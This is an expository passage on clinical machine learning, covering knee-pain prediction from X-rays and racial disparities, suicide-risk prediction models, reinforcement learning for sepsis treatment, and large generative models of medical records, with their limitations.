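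Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for the missing damage. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses their work as its case study because they built an algorithm to reduce a disparity, not just to detect one. The data covered 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose X-rays Hill's team later used. Each of the 36,369 observations covered one knee at one visit and included a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The score came from the patient's answers to a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee.

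The network received only the X-ray. Training minimised

(pain score − predicted pain score)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on 19 X-ray features).

The features included the radiologists' grade. The network predicted them as a side task, which was meant to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. The researchers chose λ to get the best predictions of pain.

Suppose two knees both have grade 2, but one patient scores 90 for pain and the other 70. A network trained to predict only the grade does best by giving both knees the same output, so training doesn't push it to learn what distinguishes them. Training it to predict pain does, because giving both knees the same output then increases its error.

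Pierson and colleagues tested the network on 1,295 patients whom they had kept out of training. They measured the racial gap by fitting

pain score = a + b × severity + c × group,

where c is the difference that remains between Black patients and others whose knees are equally severe. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, and repeated the analysis for income and education.

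| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the usual label discarded, and automating that label would not recover it. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* compared clinicians' grades with a network's in 359 people in their seventies from Hertfordshire, England. The clinicians' grades distinguished people with pain or impaired function from those without, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70, and the network's grades performed about the same among women.

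### What the knee result leaves open

The network might have used shortcuts, since a model can predict beer drinking from the same X-rays. Pierson's team published a heat map in which the areas around the joint most influenced the prediction. This is weak reassurance, because *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out that the diet models had heat maps too, and those were misleading. A better test was to train the network at four of the five study sites and apply it at the fifth. Averaged over the five sites, its predictions explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. But all five sites belonged to one research project, and the researchers say the findings need testing in independent populations.

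The network could also have recognised race, as some chest X-ray models can, and learned that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education. This shows that the network learned more than race, but race may still have contributed to the 43%.

In another of their experiments, a network trained without any Black patients could not learn a link between being Black and reporting pain, yet it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, or roughly 20%. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional share may come from types of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, but part of it could come from the networks recognizing race.

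A pain score is also an imperfect measure of what is wrong with a knee. Mood, poor sleep and fear of movement can affect the answers, and people may use the same scale differently. The network explained 16% of the variation in scores and the grade explained 10%, so most of it remains unexplained. A doctor should not use a low predicted score to dispute a patient's report of pain.

Nobody knows which features the network used or whether they cause pain. Some may instead result from pain, since someone with a sore knee may bend it less or put less weight on it, and the X-ray might show the effects. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted worse pain were more likely to have severe pain later. This makes the prediction useful but does not show that treating the knee would help.

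This uncertainty affects the most practical result. If surgeons chose among severely painful knees using the network's severity score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit, which a trial would have to establish.

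### What suicide-risk models can see

About half of the adults who die by suicide in the United States see a health professional in the four weeks before their death. Many researchers have therefore tried to identify people at risk from data that clinics already hold. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* used diagnoses, test results, procedures and medications from more than 3.7 million patients in five health systems. Other models add age, sex, past visits and neighbourhood deprivation.

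That study used a naive Bayes classifier, which calculates

odds of an attempt = overall odds × ratio for code 1 × ratio for code 2 × …

Each ratio compares how often a code appears in the records of people who later attempted suicide and people who did not. If the overall risk is 1%, a diagnosis with a ratio of 5 and a drug with a ratio of 2 would together raise a patient's risk to about 9%. The method is "naive" because it treats the codes as independent. A patient who has the diagnosis is more likely to take the drug, so multiplying the two ratios can count much of the evidence twice.

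None of these inputs records despair, intent or a recent loss. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* acknowledges that its data included no measures of life events and only one questionnaire completed by patients. Ruth Keller's husband died in the spring, but no field in her record shows this. If she were in despair, a model's inputs would still show only a 71-year-old woman with a heart prescription and a chest infection.

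Some patients have hardly any recent record to analyse. *Clinical warning signs preceding severe suicide attempts requiring pediatric intensive care* (2026) found that 36 of 116 young patients (31%) had no documented visit to the hospital system in the year before their suicide attempt. Some may have gone elsewhere for care, but those visits would not be in the records available to a model at that hospital.

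### Clinicians, records and patients compared

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of information about 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide, in steps of 10 percentage points. The patient spent about 25 minutes answering questions on a tablet about suicidal thoughts, past attempts, trauma and treatment. A naive Bayes model estimated this risk using the patient's record from before the visit.

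The researchers then looked for suicide attempts in follow-up surveys and medical records. After adjustment for patients who dropped out, 12.9% had attempted suicide within one month and 22.0% within six months.

| Information used | AUROC, one month | AUROC, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Record | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Record and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
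| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and record | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The patients' answers predicted better than the record, especially over six months, and adding other information to them helped little. The standard errors were 0.03 to 0.05, so the small differences among the last four rows could easily be due to chance. A hospital would not need the full questionnaire, since twenty of its questions combined with the record gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78.

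The way the study counted attempts may favour the patients' answers. Patients who report past attempts on a tablet are probably more willing to report a new one in a follow-up survey. If a patient conceals both and no hospital codes the new attempt, the study counts a low-risk prediction as correct. The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians, who had to estimate the risk if the patient went untreated. They often recommended admission for patients they considered high-risk, and admission may have prevented some attempts.

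Clinicians can also hear the relevant facts and combine them badly. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of 812,114 assessments at 12 hospitals. Clinicians recorded answers to structured questions, then rated overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. In emergency departments, this rating predicted suicide attempts within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.60, while a model using all 87 recorded items reached 0.76. In outpatient clinics, the figures were 0.77 and 0.87. The model's advantage came from information the clinicians had already obtained by asking and entered in coded fields.

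### Patients who deny suicidal thoughts

Patients may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear stigma or being kept in hospital, and others become suicidal only after the visit. Many clinics stop asking after the first negative answer. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a usual procedure in which the assessment may end if a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a short depression questionnaire. Supporters of record-based models argue that past diagnoses and visits can identify some of these patients.

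*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covered 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Nurses typically asked up to six questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while a model estimated risk from the record without showing clinicians the result. About 31% of the suicide attempts recorded in the next 30 days followed a visit at which the patient had reported no such thoughts or behaviour.

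The record model had an AUROC of 0.73 for suicide attempts within 30 days, and a model using the patients' answers had 0.82. The best combination used the answers when patients reported any risk and the record when they did not, and it reached 0.89. The answers' AUROC fell from 0.84 for attempts within 7 days to 0.77 within 180 days, while the record's rose from 0.73 to 0.76. This makes sense if answers mostly reflect how a patient feels now and records reflect a longer history of illness.

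The practical benefit is smaller than the increase to 0.89 suggests. When the highest-scoring 5% of visits were flagged, the answers alone identified 73% of the attempts and the combined models identified 70% to 76%. The record mostly helped to rank people who had denied everything, few of whom would score high enough to be flagged. A hospital that could follow up 10% of patients would gain more, because at that threshold the combined models identified 78% to 80% of the attempts.

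*Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared screening questions with an algorithm based on patient records among 19,653 young emergency patients. Screening flagged 8.1% of the patients, and the researchers set the algorithm to flag the same share. The algorithm identified 50.7% of those who later attempted suicide, compared with 36.5% for screening. Each method also found patients the other missed, 125 for the algorithm and 55 for screening. Staff knew the screening results, so some patients who screened positive may have received help that prevented an attempt, which would make screening look less accurate than it was.

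### High AUROCs and few correct warnings

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that measured suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed a defined group of people, the models had an average sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, with a specificity of 95% for both. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

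Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients after treating them for self-harm, and 200 of them die by suicide within a year. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% will flag 100 of the patients who die by suicide and 490 who do not. About 17% of its warnings will be correct, and the other 100 suicides will be among patients it classed as low-risk. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about one in a thousand of the same model's warnings would be correct.

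Study design can hide this problem. For self-harm, the average AUROC was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies. A case-control study compares people who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not. Cases often make up half of the sample, which makes the positive predictive value far higher than it would be in a clinic.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering effective aftercare without first sorting patients by risk. Nock and colleagues, however, consider their best model for predicting suicide attempts within one month accurate enough to guide intensive and expensive care. It classed 28.7% of their emergency patients as high risk. This group accounted for 64.8% of attempts, and 30.7%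 of the people in it attempted suicide.

The disagreement is partly about populations and partly about what happens to patients with low scores. Nock and colleagues studied people already in a psychiatric crisis, among whom attempts were common, and also questioned the patients themselves. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a test with 95% specificity needed only 17% sensitivity to make a follow-up programme cost-effective. The models in their review easily exceed that, but Spittal and colleagues object that people below the threshold would go without help they could have used. This objection is strongest if a hospital uses a low score to withhold basic care. Nock and colleagues would not do this, because even the lowest-risk patients in their study were at high enough risk to justify inexpensive help such as a safety plan.

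### A trial of alerts

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested whether alerts from Vanderbilt's record-based model lead clinicians to ask about suicide. The trial took place in neurology clinics, which did not routinely screen for suicide risk. When the model predicted at least a 2% risk of an attempt within 30 days, the software randomly showed either a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician or a notice in the patient's summary panel that did not.

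Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the notice (4%). They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the notice, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. The model therefore prompted clinicians to have the conversation rather than replacing it. The alerts appeared at only 8% of all visits, which limited the interruption.

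The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts, and neither group had any on record in the next 30 days. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. Its average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded and the assessments may have prevented others, but most patients had no assessment. The trial in the 2025 protocol covers three large health systems and has suicide attempts as its main outcome, so it could provide a better answer.

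### Models in new places

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested a published model on more than 750,000 visits at a Massachusetts health system. The model was trained on nearly 20 million visits to seven other systems. In Massachusetts, its AUROC was 0.67 for primary care and 0.65 for mental health clinics. At the threshold used in the study, it identified 25% of primary care visits that were followed by a suicide attempt and 3% of such visits in mental health clinics.

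Models retrained on the local data scored far higher, with AUROCs of up to 0.80 in primary care and 0.98 in mental health clinics. The 0.98 is probably too optimistic for new patients, because the researchers split the data by visit rather than by patient. If someone visited a clinic six times in the 90 days before an attempt, all six visits would be labelled as preceding an attempt, and some could fall in the training data and others in the test data. The model could then score well by recognising that person's combination of age, diagnoses and prescriptions.

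### Distress in text, voice and behaviour

Clinical notes can contain a patient's own words, which codes leave out. A 2025 Spanish study by Martinez-Romo and colleagues, which Spittal and colleagues include, tested a language model that used free-text notes. The model identified 90.7% of psychiatric patients treated for self-harm, with a specificity of 97.0% and a positive predictive value of 87%. But this was a case-control study of 778 patients, 18% of whom had been treated for self-harm. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 2% harmed themselves, the model's positive predictive value would fall to about 38%.

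Notes also reflect how much risk the clinician suspects, much as nurses' charting reflects how worried they are. Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt* that clinicians may quote patients more often when they think the risk of a suicide attempt is higher.

Other methods try to measure a patient's state without relying on what the patient chooses to disclose. Nock and colleagues' study included two reaction-time tests, given on a tablet, of associations with death and suicide. Such tests had predicted suicide attempts in earlier research, but in this study the record score and direct answers about suicidal thoughts and behaviour dominated the 20 most influential inputs to the one-month model.

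Recordings of a patient's voice or face might also reveal distress that the patient does not mention. None of the 53 studies in the 2025 review used such recordings, so the review does not show whether they predict self-harm. Developers of a tool that used them would face the same choice of label as with the knee X-rays. A tool trained on questionnaire scores would learn to reproduce patients' answers, including false denials, while one trained on clinicians' ratings would learn to imitate judgements that predicted attempts poorly in emergency departments. Later suicide attempts would be a better label, but they are rare. At the rate seen at Vanderbilt, researchers would have to record nearly 60,000 visits to include 100 followed by an attempt within 30 days.

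## Reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment: an objective written as a reward

The models described so far make predictions, and staff decide how to act on them. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the actions itself, so its developers have to specify its goal. At each step the system receives a state, which summarises the situation, and picks an action. The reward is a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time.

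A program can learn a board game by trial and error over millions of games. Medical researchers can't let a program experiment on patients that way, so they usually train it on records of what doctors did and what happened next.

Sepsis attracts this research because doctors must repeatedly make the same difficult choices. They give intravenous fluids to fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, to raise blood pressure. Too much of either can do harm, and practice varies widely.

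### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described the best-known system of this kind. They trained it on intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They built it in five steps:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and test values.
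2. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group became a state.
3. They sorted fluid doses into five levels, from none to the largest quarter of doses, and did the same for vasopressors. This gave a grid of 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
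5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no reward before the end.

The computer then calculated the value of each action *a* in each state *s*:

value(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (reward on reaching s′ + 0.99 × value of the best action in s′).

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state, the policy recommends the action with the highest value.

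On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test data, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy's estimated score was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. Patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched the policy's, and more often the further the doses differed in either direction.

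*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models like this could cut the death rate from around 13% to around 5%. That would be remarkable, given that randomised trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths.

### When the reason for a dose is missing

The 750 states reflected vital signs and test values, but not how a patient looked or why a doctor chose a dose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that very sick patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, leading an analysis to wrongly blame the fluids. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors co-wrote these guidelines.

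Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded values and so fall into the same state. Half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that doctors notice but do not enter in a coded field. Doctors usually give these patients more fluid. Suppose also that more fluid reduces the risk of death for all 200 patients.

| | More fluid | Less fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 12 of 20 die (60%) |
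| Normal skin | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All patients in the state | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 20 of 100 die (20%) |

The algorithm has only the bottom row of the table. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average reward is 34 for more fluid and 60 for less, so the policy recommends less fluid for all 200 patients. If the hospital followed it, 70 would die, compared with 53 under the doctors' own decisions and 45 if everyone received more fluid.

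Checking the policy against the old records would not reveal the mistake, because 20% of patients whose treatment matched the policy died, compared with 33% of the others. Adding a coded field for mottled skin would correct the recommendation, because more fluid is better in both upper rows.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem with real data when it applied a standard algorithm to 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. The resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to treatments that doctors had rarely or never tried.

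The AI Clinician's developers excluded rare transitions partly to prevent this. Their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the remaining states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer had. The developers also point out that the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it cannot simply have learned that untreated patients survive.

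Missing information can lead an algorithm to favour more treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets until a doctor restores it with a vasopressor. If this all happens within four hours, the summary of that period may show only a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor. An algorithm could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

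Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system and published one patient's chart. The patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for hours while their policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that one patient proves little. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, and that "external factors most probably explain this peculiar profile". If so, those factors were missing from the data, and any policy trained on the data would have had to learn from the doctors' decision without them.

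Recommendations can also depend on how the computer groups the patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point. The policies learned from the later groupings matched the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to past patients under a new policy. They usually estimate it by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy recommends. In importance sampling, each patient's weight is the product, over all the steps of the stay, of

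probability that the policy chooses the recorded action / probability that doctors choose it.

If the policy recommends a single dose at each step, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor gives a different one. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, independently at each step, one in 16 patients with a four-step stay will match throughout, but only one in 8,192 with a 13-step stay.

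Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The researchers concluded that old records are better suited for evaluating small changes to current practice than for evaluating new treatment strategies.

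The AI Clinician's developers softened this rule by letting the policy choose other actions 1% of the time, so a mismatch greatly reduced how much a patient counted in the evaluation but did not exclude the patient. Jeter and colleagues still noticed a warning sign in the results, because in most of the 500 versions the developers built, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors did.

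Both sides agree that a no-treatment policy scores well because the method evaluates it almost entirely on patients who received no treatment, and these were the healthiest. They disagree about whether the AI policy benefited in a similar way. Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy can score well by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases, because patients who died despite good care then hardly count against it. Komorowski and colleagues see no indication that this happened. Checking which patients received the largest weights would help settle this, and the 2018 paper recommends that researchers always examine the weights.

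The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy much like the AI Clinician's, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs showed the fewest deaths where the doses matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap between the given and recommended doses mostly identified very sick patients. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their own graph. It averaged the differences over each stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

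The reply also reports a simulation in which the model estimated a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' treatment, close to the actual 22.5%. But like the pneumonia model's accurate predictions, this match does not show what would happen if the treatment changed.

### Survival as the whole objective

A reward based only on survival gives the same +100 to a patient who walks out of hospital and to one who leaves in constant pain or no longer able to live alone. It also leaves out what patients want. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients from whom staff had apparently withdrawn treatment, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They identified these patients from stopped vasopressors and death within a day, not from any record of the patients' wishes. Someone who accepted fluids but refused a ventilator could remain in the data, with nothing to explain why doctors had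 not used one.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as a safe blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors act on these within hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels has sometimes worsened survival, and that senior doctors often warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". The 2019 guidelines also caution that rewarding only blood pressure could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors.

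Survival is the safer target, but it is harder to learn from because the algorithm receives only one result after a dozen or more decisions, with little to indicate which of them mattered.

### Changed rewards and added constraints

Later researchers have tried rewards between these extremes. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combined factors that contribute to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. Others have restricted the actions, for example by ruling out doses that clinicians consider unsafe in particular situations. The system in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) could not recommend vasopressors in any state where doctors had never used them, so its agreement with doctors about vasopressors was partly a result of this restriction.

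Restricting the available actions can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues limited a system to recommending whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had no other way to respond to patients who needed more care, and the overuse disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

A reward can itself carry information about how ill patients were before treatment. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested this with 44,894 Korean stroke patients and a policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, graded from 0 to 6, with a penalty for early deterioration. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 reward points (p = 0.0002). Rhee then replaced the disability part of the reward with

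−(actual disability − disability predicted from the patient's initial condition) / 6,

and adjusted the penalty in the same way. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. Even the original figure was only about 6% of the smallest difference that doctors consider important. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, and it cannot correct for signs of illness that nobody recorded.

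*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses the same Boston database and a set of 25 actions, and it evaluates its policy partly by how often it agrees with clinicians. A policy that copied the clinicians exactly would score perfectly on agreement without improving any patient's care.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a 2025 JAMA study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, examined the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin. The researchers trained a model on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, lists the rewards used to train the model.

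| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Improvement in organ function within six hours | +3 |
| Fall in lactate within six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure corrected within four hours | +1 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose within four hours | +1 |

The review points out that, on the points for survival and death alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours.

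Among 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the model recommended vasopressin for 87%, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting it earlier and at a lower norepinephrine dose. When doctors' decisions matched the model's, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when they differed (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the parts of the reward equally or used two-hour steps.

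Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the result if it were linked to both the treatment decision and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. Such a factor is plausible, since having a white blood cell count done was about as strongly linked to death in Agniel and colleagues' study. The Bottom Line notes that the model lacked heart ultrasound findings and capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin). Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may partly reflect closer attention from staff.

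Critical care doctors have interpreted the study cautiously. Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), says early vasopressin is reasonable for carefully selected patients, but that the severity of shock is likely to matter more than when the drug is started.

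### Trials

As of late 2026, no trial appears to have shown that a policy of this kind improves outcomes for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The OVISS researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. They plan to introduce it in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

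*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how such advice affects doctors by asking critical care physicians to choose treatments for patient cases and comparing their choices with experts' ratings. The comparison can show whether advice moves doctors towards treatments that experts prefer, but not whether it helps more patients survive.

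A trial of the OVISS rule would need a third group in addition to those treated by the rule and with usual care. Because the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, everyone in the third group could receive it early. In the OVISS records, starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient was not associated with fewer deaths, but that analysis could also have missed the doctors' reasons for their treatment choices. If the third group did as well as the group treated by the rule, hospitals could adopt early vasopressin without the model.

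## Larger models, clinical notes and conversations: how much of the gap they close

People often attribute failures like these to models that were too small or learned from too few patients. Epic, whose first sepsis model followed doctors' suspicions, has since tested how much scale alone helps. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models that Epic built with researchers at Microsoft and Yale. The dataset contained 115 billion coded events from the records of 118 million adults at 310 health systems.

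### Simulating a patient's future

Comet works like a language model, with medical events in place of words. Each patient's history becomes a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. A diagnosis takes up to three tokens. A laboratory result takes two, one for the test and one for the tenth of all results into which the value falls. Other tokens mark visits, drug orders, procedures and the passage of time. Training minimises the average of

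−log P(next token | the patient's earlier tokens),

which is the penalty from logistic regression extended from two possible outcomes to 7,105.

The model estimates risk by simulating many possible futures from a patient's history, one event at a time. If 12 of 60 simulated futures include a stroke within three years, the predicted risk is 20%. The same simulations can be used to estimate the risk of readmission or kidney disease, whereas an ordinary prediction model has to be trained separately for each outcome.

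Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with single-purpose models on 78 tasks. The largest version of Comet, with a billion parameters, matched or outperformed them on most tasks, but the results varied by type of task.

| Task | Largest Comet model compared with the best single-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 |
| Flare-ups of five chronic illnesses | Higher AUROC for four |
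| Outcomes in patients treated for high blood pressure | Equal or higher AUROC for 6 of 10 |
| New diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol | Lower AUROC for all |
| First diagnosis of six diseases in the general population | Higher AUROC for one |

The researchers could not explain the cholesterol results. The last row may partly reflect how Comet estimates risk from simulated futures. Each of the six diseases developed in fewer than 1.5% of patients, and Comet ran 60 simulations per patient, so the lowest risk above zero it could report was 1 in 60, or 1.7%. A patient with a true risk of 2% has about a 30% chance of getting no simulated case, and would then get the same rank as someone at almost no risk. More simulations would reduce this problem but require more computing.

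Larger versions of Comet did better on nearly every task, and on most tasks performance showed no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that small models don't use all the information in coded records.

But Comet has no access to notes, images or even vital signs. From Ruth Keller's record, it would receive her complaint of a cough and her doctor's orders, but not her temperature, pulse or blood pressure. It therefore depends heavily on what staff decided to do. In one experiment, Comet estimated patients' risk of 18 liver, pancreatic, gallbladder and rheumatic diseases during the year before diagnosis. For most of the diseases, it had flagged more than half of the patients by the last prediction. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the early flags came before doctors suspected the disease or reflected tests the doctors had already begun.

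The length-of-stay task may also have data leakage. Every model in that comparison received the patient's documented primary diagnosis, which a coder may not finalize until after discharge.

### Administrative shortcuts

Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah of Stanford University object to treating simulations as predictions in *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Stanford HAI, 2026). If 60 of a patient's 100 simulated futures include a readmission, they argue, 60% is the readmission rate in the simulations, and only a comparison with real patients can show whether it is also the patient's risk. They recommend that developers report calibration, results for both rare and common events, how often the model fails to complete a timeline, and performance in very different populations. They also want audits for administrative shortcuts, such as forecasts that rely on a discharge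 code instead of a medical condition.

Comet meets part of this standard, since its predictions of how many visits a patient would make in the next year were well calibrated. However, Waxler and colleagues split the patients at random, so the same health systems and years supplied both the training and test data. A shortcut that works throughout Epic's network would raise the scores on both sets. An audit could change one administrative code in a patient's history and check whether the forecast changes, much as DeGrave's team swapped markers on X-rays.

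*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research study. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. Its average AUROC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

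UK Biobank combines hospital admissions, general practice records, death and cancer registries and participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every person and period. Delphi-2M learned patterns created by these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times as high on average for people with other hospital records as for people without. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high.

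Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But suppose two brothers have had the same illnesses and admissions, and the database has hospital records for only one of them. The model will give the other brother a much lower risk of septicaemia because his hospital records are missing. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of how the data were assembled.

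They also tested the model, unchanged, on 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later British data. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register that covers the whole population, so differences in the available sources could hardly have helped the model rank patients there. The small drop suggests that the artefact was not the main reason the model could rank patients, even if it distorted the predicted rates.

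### Changing what the model has to predict

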